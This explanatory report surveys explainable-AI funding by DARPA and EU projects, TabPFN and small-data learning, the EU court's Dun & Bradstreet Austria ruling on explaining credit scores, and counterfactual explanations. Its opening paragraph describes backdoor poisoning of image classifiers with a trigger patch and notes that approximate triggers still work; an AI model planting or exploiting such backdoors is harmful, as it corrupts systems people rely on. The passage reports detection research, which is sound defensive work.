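Carnegie Mellon University produced perhaps the most useful result for security. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier by training it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern, such as a coloured patch, appears in the picture. The university's tool generates altered images that suggest what the pattern might be. A person then cuts out a likely patch, pastes it into other pictures and checks whether the classifier fails. As of September 2020, people using this tool detected poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of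 the time did alone. The explanation is only a suspicion until the person has tested it on the model, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg would want any explanation treated. The work also showed that an approximate copy of the pattern was enough to trigger the wrong answer, so others could exploit a poisoned model without knowing the attacker's exact pattern.

### The European projects

The EU funded explainability through separate grants, each with its own aims and partners, and through broader spending on AI, rather than through a single programme like DARPA's. In its Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the European Commission planned €50 million in 2020 for networks of AI research centres, which covered much more than explanations. It also wanted to raise an initial €100 million in 2020 for young companies working on AI and blockchain, and proposed to spend at least €1 billion a year on AI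 from 2021. These figures don't show how much went to explainability.

The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, awarded the best-known individual grant to the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti. It was worth €2.5 million over five years, according to *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, an announcement by ISTI-CNR, an institute of Italy's national research council. Giannotti set out to explain systems that, like the lender's network, turn a person's characteristics into a class or a score without revealing the reasons.

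According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Giannotti's plan covered explanations of cause and effect, tools for comparing methods, assessments by users, and case studies in health and fraud detection. It also included an ethical and legal framework for checking the results against the GDPR's provisions on explanation. DARPA's test problems had nothing comparable. But her grant was about a thirtieth of DARPA's budget, before converting currencies, so it could hardly pay for user studies on DARPA's scale. The project was still running in 2025. CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, a report on the project's work up to September that year, presents explainable AI as crucial for preserving human autonomy.

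A second group of projects focused on putting explanations into words. NL4XAI, a training network that began in October 2019, aimed to train 11 early-career researchers in methods for explaining AI systems in ordinary language. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes it as the first European training network on the subject. Its researchers combined text generation with argumentation technology, which represents the reasons for and against a conclusion. Such a network mainly produces trained people, whose value becomes clear only later, in the jobs they take.

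The official case for NL4XAI rested partly on an exaggeration. According to CORDIS's *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions*, EU rules give all citizens a right to an explanation of any decision that affects them. The GDPR right that the Commission cited in 2018 is much narrower and concerns fully automated decisions. If a loan officer really weighs up the case herself, the applicant may have no such right. Research into friendly wording for explanations is easier to justify if the law already guarantees that people will receive them.

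CORDIS also lists a project in which people and machines exchange arguments about an output, and the machine learns from the people's objections. This resembles the advice given to Berkeley's self-driving cars. The approach could help an applicant who disputes the reasons for a refusal, provided that the machine's arguments represent what the model did.

Antidote, a project under a call on explainable machine learning from CHIST-ERA, a group of national research funders, shows how easily this condition can be neglected. According to Université Côte d'Azur's *Antidote*, a high-quality explanation has to refer to the elements that contributed to the decision, suit the recipient's knowledge, use well-chosen examples and give evidence on the alternatives. It should also use additional knowledge that "might not be part of the prediction process" and be clear and "possibly convincing".

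Outside knowledge can make an explanation much easier to follow. If a model flags a high white blood cell count, for example, a doctor may want to hear that this often indicates an infection. But the model may contain no information about infections. Unless the system marks which part of the explanation comes from the model and which from a textbook, the doctor may credit the model with medical reasoning it didn't do.

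The largest of these grants went to industry. EFFRA's *XMANAI*, a project page from an association for manufacturing research, lists just under €6 million in public funding from November 2020 to April 2024, more than twice Giannotti's grant. The project addressed manufacturers' fear that opaque systems hide bias and mistakes. Factories may be a good place to try explanations, because people can often check them. If a system predicts that a machine will fail because of a worn bearing, an engineer can open the machine and look. The inspection can confirm that the bearing is worn, but not that the model relied on it. A bank can't make even this limited check on an applicant it refused, because the applicant never had a loan to repay.

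### Where the money went and where it did not

The projects divide the subject into five tasks, which received very unequal attention.

| Task | DARPA | EU projects |
|---|---|---|
| Building interpretable models | A minority of teams, such as Texas at Dallas | Case studies in Giannotti's project |
| Explaining opaque models | Most of the eleven development teams | Giannotti's project, XMANAI |
| Measuring faithfulness | Not among the shared measures; the Charles River experiments came closest | Possibly the benchmarks in Giannotti's project |
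| Fitting explanations to people | A psychology team and studies with 12,700 people | NL4XAI, Antidote, Giannotti's user assessments |
| Meeting legal duties | No test problem | Legal framework in Giannotti's project |

The most serious gap is in measuring faithfulness, because the other tasks depend on it. A psychologist can find out which wording people understand best, and a lawyer can say which reasons a bank must give, but neither can tell whether those reasons are the ones that produced the model's decision. DARPA's measures suited its own purposes, since an analyst who makes better decisions with an explanation has what she needs even if the explanation is incomplete. But a person who wants to contest a decision may need the part that was left out.

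DARPA's user research was nevertheless unusual in its field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a study in which its researcher Suh and a team that included archivists set out to count how many papers on explainable AI evaluate their methods on people. They found that papers often skip this evaluation, even for methods whose inventors claim that people can understand them.

The people about whom AI systems make decisions hardly appear in DARPA's programme. Turek lists developers, users such as soldiers, doctors and lawyers, and policymakers and regulators. Regulators want to know whether patterns of decisions are defensible and meet the rules, and he places their reviews late in a system's development. He does not list the people affected by the decisions. This omission is understandable for a military agency, which has no reason to explain itself to its targets, but it limits how much European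 lawmakers could borrow from the results.

### From explanations to the inside of the model

Public funders have since moved towards broader or more technical goals, as the Commission did with its 2021 call for proposals. In 2022 DARPA invited proposals for AI that combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning, to make systems "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy". The Commission had recommended a similar combination in its White Paper as a way to improve explainability, but DARPA now presented it mainly as a way to improve reliability.

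The White House's AI Action Plan made interpretability a top US government priority again in July 2025. It recommended a new programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. The reasons were similar to those given in 2016. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. But the plan focused on the inner workings of the most advanced models, including large language models. Research of that kind is usable mainly by specialists, whereas the earlier programme was intended for users who know nothing about machine learning.

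The plan set priorities but named no sum for the new programme. Users could still benefit from it. If researchers find reliable ways to establish what happens inside a model, they will have filled the gap that DARPA's first programme left, and someone could then build better-grounded explanations for users. But building those explanations needs its own funding, and a programme that pairs interpretability with control and robustness may spend its money on preventing dangerous behaviour instead.

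### Did the research reach working systems?

There is little public evidence that people use what DARPA's programme produced, although DARPA planned from the start for the teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits, and anyone can visit the toolkit's website. The examples in Turek's summary come from image collections, simulations and user studies, and he does not name a system in regular operation that uses the programme's explanations.

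Two of his examples came fairly close to practical use. GE Healthcare, which took part in the work on collapsed lungs, sells medical equipment and so offered a route into hospitals. The tool for finding poisoned classifiers led to a collaboration with TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research body. These partnerships show that organisations with practical needs took an interest, but not that a radiologist or an intelligence analyst ever worked with the results outside a study. The armed forces might also keep quiet about any use they made of the research, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence that it went unused than it would be for a civilian programme.

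The European projects are no easier to judge by this standard. XMANAI had the most direct connection to companies, but a grant for industrial research is evidence that there is demand for explanations, not that people use them after the grant ends. Convincing evidence would be a record of an operator, during ordinary work, overruling the system because of an explanation and turning out to be right.

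Widespread use of explanation methods would not prove that the programmes had succeeded. Gunning and Aha list a 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues among the promising research that shaped DARPA's plans. The method infers an explanation by changing a black box's inputs and observing its outputs. It was published before any of the DARPA programme's teams had started work, so a bank that uses it today may not be benefiting from either DARPA's or the EU's research funding.

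## Systems that need less data

The other relevant priority on the European Commission's 2018 list is data efficiency, which means reaching a given accuracy with less training data. It matters most to organisations with few past cases to learn from, such as a new lender.

### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of training examples grows. Suppose a lender wants to know how many customers with one missed payment go on to default, and the true figure is 20%. With records of 100 such customers, its estimate will typically be about 4 percentage points out. With 400 customers the error falls to about 2 points, and with 1,600 to about 1 point. The error follows the inverse square root of the number of examples, n:

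error = c / √n

Here c is 40 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times.

Models with many parameters often have curves of a similar shape, though the power of n varies and the error usually levels off above zero. The lender cannot tell from its records which customers will lose their jobs next year, and more data of the same kind will not change that. A data-efficient method mainly reduces c. If it halves c, the lender reaches the same accuracy with a quarter of the data.

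### Other sources of information

A method that needs fewer examples has to get information from another source, such as a model that has already been trained. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare disease can take a network that learned to detect edges and textures from millions of other images, and adjust its parameters on the 200 scans. This technique, called transfer learning, works only to the extent that the two tasks have something in common.

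The earlier training doesn't need labels, which are often expensive because a doctor has to write them. In self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of a scan, and the model learns by predicting it. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* notes that developers can often adapt models trained this way with fewer labels and still equal or beat models built for a single task.

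When labels are expensive, researchers can also reduce the number they need by choosing which examples to label, which is called active learning. For example, a loan officer might accept everyone above an income limit that she has never written down. With 1,000 applicants ranked by income, asking her about them at random could take hundreds of answers to find the exact limit. Asking about the middle applicant, and then about the middle of whichever half still contains the limit, takes ten. The saving shrinks when her answers are inconsistent. If the label is whether someone repays a loan, a lender can get it only by lending them the money.

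Developers can also create examples, for instance by flipping and cropping photographs or by simulating thousands of near-collisions that would be dangerous to stage. A model trained on simulated examples also learns the simulator's mistakes.

People can also reduce the data a model needs by building in what they already know. A lender could require that an extra missed payment never raises a credit score, so the model doesn't have to learn this from examples. Neural-symbolic hybrids go further by combining a neural network with written rules. Suppose a system has to add two handwritten two-digit numbers. A network trained only on pictures and totals has 10,000 combinations to cover. A hybrid uses a network to read the digits and an ordinary addition rule to combine them, so the network only has to learn ten digits.

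Hybrids can therefore help with both of the Commission's priorities, since a person can read the rule and the system needs less data because of it. But the network that recognizes the digits is still opaque, and somebody has to know the rule beforehand, which nobody does for predicting who will repay a loan.

### How TabPFN works

TabPFN is a network that predicts a missing column in a table, as a lender does when it estimates defaults. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the best-known version. The paper reports that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular website for comparing such models, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

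Ordinary transfer learning is difficult with tables because a 3 may mean years at an address in one table and a dose of a drug in another. TabPFN transfers a way of learning from tables instead. Its developers taught it this with invented data:

1. A program draws a random causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.
2. It gives the arrows random calculations, such as small neural networks or decision trees, and adds noise.
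3. It sends random numbers through the graph, once for each row, and picks some of the variables as columns and another as the target.
4. It hides the target in some of the rows, and the network trains by predicting the hidden values.

The developers repeated this for about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. None of the tables contained a real person's data.

A lender with 300 past customers can then give the finished network all 300 rows at once, plus a row for a new applicant, with the outcome left blank. In each layer, every cell takes in information from the other cells in its row, then from those in its column. The applicant's cells can draw on those of past customers, but not the other way round. The network returns a probability of default in a single pass, without any change to its parameters. This is in-context learning, which also allows a language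 model to pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions.

In theory, the network approximates a Bayesian prediction:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D)

Here x is the applicant's data, y her outcome, D the table of past customers, and h one of the mechanisms that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these mechanisms, giving more weight to those that fit the 300 customers and to those that were common among the invented tables. The invented tables make up for the shortage of real data, but the network will predict badly if lending works in a way they seldom represent.

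### Results and limits

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with models that combine many decision trees, which had been the strongest models for tables for about 20 years. Their main tests used 29 tables for classification and 28 for predicting numbers, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each table got 1 and the worst got 0. On the classification tables, TabPFN scored 0.939 without tuning and took 2.8 seconds on average. CatBoost, the strongest tree method, scored 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. The scaling exaggerates small differences, so these figures show that TabPFN usually won but not by how much.

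TabPFN did as well with half the examples as the next best method did with all of them. If error were exactly c/√n, where n is the number of examples, TabPFN's c would be about 29% lower than that method's. But with a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, a thousand times as long as CatBoost.

The size limits have since risen quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company that now develops the model, lists them as follows:

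| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 (the *Nature* version) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs was more cautious when it released some of these models. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gave a limit of 50,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) claimed leading performance only on tables with up to a million rows and 200 features, or up to 100,000 rows and 2,000 features.

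Prior Labs has a commercial interest in these results, and SAP (2026), the German business software company, now describes it as "an SAP company". Some of the clearest evidence of TabPFN's limits comes from Prior Labs' own staff, who worked with several universities on *Beyond IID* (2026). They tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Pre-trained models like TabPFN matched or beat the others on most tables of up to 100,000 rows, but older methods did better on larger tables and on "grouped" data, where a model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital or country it has no records from. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, though carefully tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped data, on very large tables and on predicting later cases from earlier ones, which lenders always have to do.

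*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and 27 methods on seven datasets of losses after default. TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their lead was largest on data with few examples or very few defaults, which a new lender would expect to have. The advantage is less certain in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that older methods did just as well.

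### Little data and no reasons

A new lender that used TabPFN-3.5 could work with data on only a few hundred past customers, but its scores would come from a network of 220 million parameters that nobody can interpret. An applicant's score would also depend more directly on the other customers in the table than it would with a conventional network, and removing one of them may change it. A complete explanation of why she was refused a loan would have to mention other people's loans, which the lender must keep confidential.

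TabPFN-3 does make one step visible. To classify a case, it takes a weighted average of the outcomes in the table. If past customers with 60% of the weight defaulted, it estimates a 60% probability that the applicant will default. A lender could look up which customers had the most weight. But the network calculates those weights from its internal representation of each row, so the lender would see which customers it treated as similar to the applicant, but not why. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses the same kind of average to make predictions easier to inspect, and it also leaves unexplained why the network treats certain rows as similar.

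Hollmann and colleagues used feature attributions to explain TabPFN's predictions and reported that the model learns simple relationships between inputs and outcomes. But *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) argues that such scores don't reveal the mechanism that produced a decision. Research on the mechanism has barely started. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tries to establish which components cause which parts of the calculation. It appeared almost a year and a half after the *Nature* article and describes itself as the first causal study of its kind.

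The mechanism may be simpler than the size of these networks suggests. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main processing blocks in each of eight such models with a single linear calculation, the kind the lender's formula uses. Across 171 datasets, the median loss in AUC was at most 0.002. The shortened network needs less computation but is no easier to read, because the linear calculation combines hundreds of unnamed internal quantities instead of familiar ones like the income and missed payments in the lender's formula.

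When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only one block, the six models with the simpler design lost the most on monks-2, an artificial dataset in which a case is positive if exactly two of its six features have their first possible value. A person can state that logical rule in one sentence, and a hybrid that contained it would need no training examples.

Prior Labs also offers to convert TabPFN-3 into a smaller network or a collection of decision trees, partly for companies whose regulators require familiar types of model. This may satisfy a regulator, but a large collection of trees is still too complex for a person to read.

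### Where the two aims agree

Small rule-based models need little data for the same reason that people can read them, which is that there are few of them to choose from. Suppose a lender wants a formula with three whole-number weights between −20 and 20 and a pass mark between 0 and 100. It has about 7 million formulas to choose from. The danger with a small dataset is that one of them fits the past customers by luck. A standard result in statistics gives the number of examples that guards against this:

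n = ln(2H / δ) / (2ε²)

H is the number of possible models, ε is the largest acceptable gap between a model's error rate on past customers and its true error rate, and δ is the chance that some model exceeds that gap. For a gap of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the lender needs about 3,900 past loans. With the same gap and chance, a network with a million parameters, each limited to two values, would need about 139 million loans.

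The result is a worst-case guarantee, and both kinds of model usually need much less data. Networks do so well in practice that the second figure is a poor guide to how many loans a lender would need. The first is more useful because a lender could collect 3,900 loans and would then know that its formula's record was not luck.

A small model's weakness is that its accuracy can level off too low. If missed payments matter only for people on low incomes, for example, a formula that adds up points will keep making the same mistakes however many loans the lender records. TabPFN can pick up such a pattern, so it is tempting even for a lender that would prefer a readable model.

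### What happened to the priority

TabPFN is data-efficient only if one leaves out the data used to train it. The lender supplies 300 rows, but the developers of the *Nature* version used 100 million tables, and Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens, the small units in which a network processes data. Large language models are also trained on vast amounts of text, after which a user can set a new task with a few examples or just an instruction. The 2018 strategy defined the priority as using less data to train AI, and by that definition these models are a step backwards. But they give the organisations that use them much of what the Commission could have hoped for.

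These systems also serve some of the Commission's possible aims better than others. A European company with few customers gains a great deal. The invented tables used for training contain no personal data, which makes it easier to comply with the GDPR, although the lender still has to feed its own customers' records into the network. The effect on energy use is harder to judge, because one long training run replaces many hours of tuning by users, but each prediction requires a larger network.

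EU policy has meanwhile moved towards computing capacity and access to data. In 2018 the European Commission had already credited recent advances in deep learning to "large data sets and unprecedented computing power" and promised continued support for high-performance computing and microelectronics. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 made computing infrastructure and data two of its main themes. The plan proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, for training very large models. A Data Union Strategy followed in November 2025 to make more data available for AI.

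More computing power could help European developers build the large models that let others work with little data, but it isn't always what they lack. Researchers in Freiburg and Berlin trained the version of TabPFN published in *Nature* on eight graphics cards of a type sold for home computers. Their main advance was working out what to put in the invented tables used to train it.

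## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the right to an explanation

A company with few past customers can also buy predictions. Banks, phone operators and online shops ask credit agencies for a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay. The customer usually has no dealings with the agency, so if a low score leads to a refusal, it is unclear who must explain it. A woman in Vienna spent years trying to get an explanation, and her case led the EU's highest court to decide what people are entitled to learn about such decisions.

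### "Equal weighting"

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), then called Bisnode.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from what D&B had told her how it had calculated the score.

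Even if the claim of "equal weighting" is true, it explains very little. Suppose the data were her age, sex and address. An agency has to turn an address into a number before it can weigh it, and CK did not know what number hers had received. If each item is scored out of 100 and counts for a third, a woman with 80 points for each scores 80. Another woman of the same age scores 60 if her address gets only 20 points, so the address accounts for the whole difference even though the weights are equal.

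The ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already told her enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling had marked her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B had apparently explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what D&B had to tell her, and whether she must be able to check that it was true.

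### A right that the articles do not name

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

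The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding introductory text that courts use to help interpret the law. The recital repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Lawyers disagreed about what this meant before the GDPR applied. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defended the same view that year in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They pointed out that companies must also give people information about the logic when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain. A general overview, such as a privacy notice, would be enough at that stage, and they read Article 15 in the same way.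 Selbst and Powles, however, argued in the same year that, whatever it is called, the right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation.

The wording favours the first view. The article and the recital list nearly the same safeguards, so the legislators very likely left explanation out of the article on purpose. But a person can make a request under Article 15 after a decision, when there is something specific to explain, and she can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

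### Whose decision it is

Credit agencies could also avoid giving explanations by saying that they only calculate scores and that their clients make the decisions. Kurier's *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht* reports that CRIF, one of the leading agencies in Austria, still says that it calculates the probability that someone will fail to pay and that its clients interpret the figure. On this view, the agency has no decision to explain, and the phone operator that made the decision doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

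The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines what the agency's client does and the person suffers significantly as a result. The Court had put CK's case on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case. The Vienna court then kept its questions before the Court because the judgment did not settle what an explanation must contain.

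### What the Court required

The Court answered in February 2025. It compared the word "meaningful" across the EU's languages. Some versions stress how useful the information is, others stress how important it is, and the English and German ones also stress how easy it is to understand. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. It also considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court also cited recital 71, which is not binding, in support of its reading.

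An agency must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court added that the company has this duty even when the calculation is complicated.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and the Court also wants a short one that a layperson can follow. The lender's formula would probably satisfy both demands, but they may conflict for a large network, since any short account leaves out most of what the network does. The Court didn't say how much an agency may leave out.

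The language versions of the judgment may also differ on an important point. In English, the person must be able to understand "which" of her data the agency used. Volksstimme's *EuGH stärkt Transparenz bei Bonitätsbewertung* quotes the Court's announcement in German, the language of the case, which says she must also be able to understand how the agency used them. A lender could meet the English requirement by naming income, address and missed payments, but to meet the German one it would also have to say something about how they count. The German version fits better with a duty to explain the procedure.

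### The expert's list

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out the minimum that D&B had to disclose. His or her list went further than what the Court of Justice later required:

| The expert's minimum | The Court of Justice |
|---|---|
| The personal data that D&B used to form each factor | Required |
| The mathematical formula | Not enough on its own, and not necessarily required |
| The value CK received for each factor | Not mentioned |
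| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | Not mentioned |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | No automatic right; an authority or court decides what she may see |

With the first three items, CK could recalculate her score herself. The fourth would show her, for instance, whether moving to the next street would have changed it. The last was meant to let her check the others, because a false formula would be unlikely to reproduce a year's worth of scores.

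The Court said that the Vienna court could instead decide it was enough for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result.

The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this only in part. CK can use her general right of access to check that D&B's data about her are correct, and to demand the profile that D&B made for the phone operator if she lacks it. D&B must also explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it sent her. But the Court gave her no means of checking whether the explanation is true, so she may be unable to tell if D&B convincingly describes a procedure it never used.

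A public authority is better placed to check the refusal. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An authority that receives the formula could run it on CK's data and see whether it produces the refusal. But the Court asked authorities only to balance the interests, so the ruling does not require this test.

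Both sides welcomed the judgment, which suggests that it left a good deal open. Germany's federation of consumer organisations called it a milestone and expected people to be told the criteria and their weights, according to Volksstimme. SCHUFA said that, on a first assessment, it already met the requirements.

### What followed in Austria

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), interpreted the judgment strictly. Twelve days after the ruling, it wrote to the credit agencies' trade association that a general description of the method would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the individual's own case. Agencies that wanted to keep something secret would have to show it to the authority, and those that failed to answer properly or to cooperate could be fined.

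The Supreme Administrative Court has been more favourable to the agencies. According to CRIF, which was a party to the case, the court ruled in March 2026 that details such as partial scores or components of a calculation model can remain secret, after a balancing of interests, if they would reveal a protected method. CRIF's description appears in Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026), and the judgment itself may be less one-sided. If the description is right, agencies can sometimes withhold the value for each factor and the formula, which the expert in CK's case considered the minimum.

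A second ruling narrowed the group of people who can ask for an explanation. A man had requested information from a credit agency in 2021, two years after a mail-order company had looked up his score. A lower court sided with him because such scores generally decide whether a customer may pay later. The higher court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned this in June. It held that the right in Article 15(1)(h) requires a particular automated decision with a significant effect on the person, not just the possibility of one, and that the lower court had not established that such a decision was made.

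This makes the right difficult to use, because the man has to show that the score largely determined the mail-order company's decision before he can obtain an explanation, and only the company knows whether it did. Kosmo's *OGH-Urteil gegen CRIF* advises refused customers to ask the company first whether it consulted an agency, which one, and what part the score played. A company that wants to avoid trouble has little reason to answer fully.

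The dispute has moved on to whether agencies may calculate some of these scores at all. *Datenschützer noyb verklagt Auskunftei CRIF wegen Bonitätsbewertungen* (Schwarz-Goerlich, 2026) reports that the privacy organisation noyb sued CRIF in June 2026 and was preparing a collective action for damages of about €500 per person. According to noyb, the scores of around 90% of the people concerned depend only on age, sex and address, because CRIF has no financial data on them. CRIF disputes this. Its data protection expert says in *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (News) that the score also depends on frequent moves, the number of a person's email addresses and phone numbers, and how long the person has been in the database.

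These items have little to do with whether a particular person pays her bills. Even if an agency explained such a score faithfully and clearly, the customer would still object to it. Austria's Supreme Court partly sided with the critics in August 2026. Kosmo reports that it ruled that an agency may not use names, addresses and birth dates collected for marketing in its credit checks, even just to identify people.

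The law on explanations may change further. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report another request for the Court of Justice to rule on automated scoring. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

If agencies may keep their formulas and partial scores secret, they are likely to favour the Court's suggested alternative of stating how different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017 as a way to help people without revealing how a model works. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 a year, and that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

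They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They argued that counterfactuals serve all three purposes, and that companies should provide them for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person was also involved.

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for the smallest change to the person's data that produces the desired result. The search resembles training in reverse: the model's parameters stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the data. It looks for the altered data x′ that solve:

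min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the person's real data, f is the model, y′ is the result she wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first part is a penalty for missing the desired result, and λ sets its size. The program raises λ until the result is close enough. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can lead to several different counterfactuals.

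The distance d needs care because the data come in different units. A program cannot compare €1,400 with seven years directly. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. Adding up the changes in this way also favours explanations that alter only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

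The refused loan applicant would have 31 points without the missed payment, and exactly the 30 she needs with an income of €3,900 or with ten years at her address. Which change is the smallest depends on the lender's other customers. Suppose that two lenders use the same formula, and that the deviation is one missed payment and four years at both. Incomes vary more at the second lender, with a deviation of €2,000 instead of €700:

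| Change | Distance at the first lender | Distance at the second lender |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Income of €3,900 instead of €2,500 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Ten years at the address instead of three | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The formula, her data and her score are the same at both lenders, but the first would tell her about the missed payment and the second about her income.

### True but incomplete

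A counterfactual is correct about the altered data it describes, because the search for it runs the model on that data. This is an advantage over the lender's misleading letter, which blamed a missed payment that had not affected its network's output. But the search has to use the model that made the decision. If D&B ran the search on the profile that showed CK to be very creditworthy, it would learn nothing about the refusal.

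A correct statement can still give the applicant a wrong idea of the rule. Suppose the lender tells her about both the missed payment and the income of €3,900. She might conclude that the lender accepts anyone who has no missed payments or earns at least €3,900, since both statements fit that rule. Her brother, who has no missed payments, earns €1,500 and moved a year ago, would then expect to get a loan. But the formula gives him 17 points, so the lender refuses him.

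*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods give only one kind of sufficient reason for individual cases. In the lender's case, removing the missed payment is sufficient to get the loan but not necessary, because a higher income would also be enough. An applicant who hears only about the payment may think it was the only obstacle.

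Wachter and colleagues show how much a single counterfactual can hide. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam result and race, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored the different units, the search produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the better measure, the counterfactual for one Black student was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been "white".

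The white students' explanations mentioned only the exam, although the same network had also processed their race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that mentions race shows the result depended on it, but the absence of race from a counterfactual doesn't show that race had no effect. They think statistics on many decisions are a better way to find systematic bias.

Counterfactuals are even harder to use for images, because changes that people can barely see may cause a network to classify a picture as something completely different. Such a change is a counterfactual by definition, but it doesn't help a doctor understand why the network classified a scan as showing a tumour. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them for images.

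### From a changed number to a changed life

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes the strongest criticism of counterfactuals, which is that people cannot change one number in their file without changing others. Suppose the refused applicant hears that she needs an income of €3,900 and moves to another city for a job that pays exactly that. Her years at the address fall from three to zero, her new score is 24, and the lender refuses her again. The lender's original statement was true, but it did not mention that she also had to stay at her address.

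They also object to measuring distance by how much a feature varies among a lender's customers, because the applicant cares about how much money, time and effort a change would take. One applicant can easily get a better-paid job, while another cannot take one because she is caring for a sick parent. Applicants also have other aims in life, and nobody should stay in a job with poor health insurance because a lender advised her to increase her length of employment.

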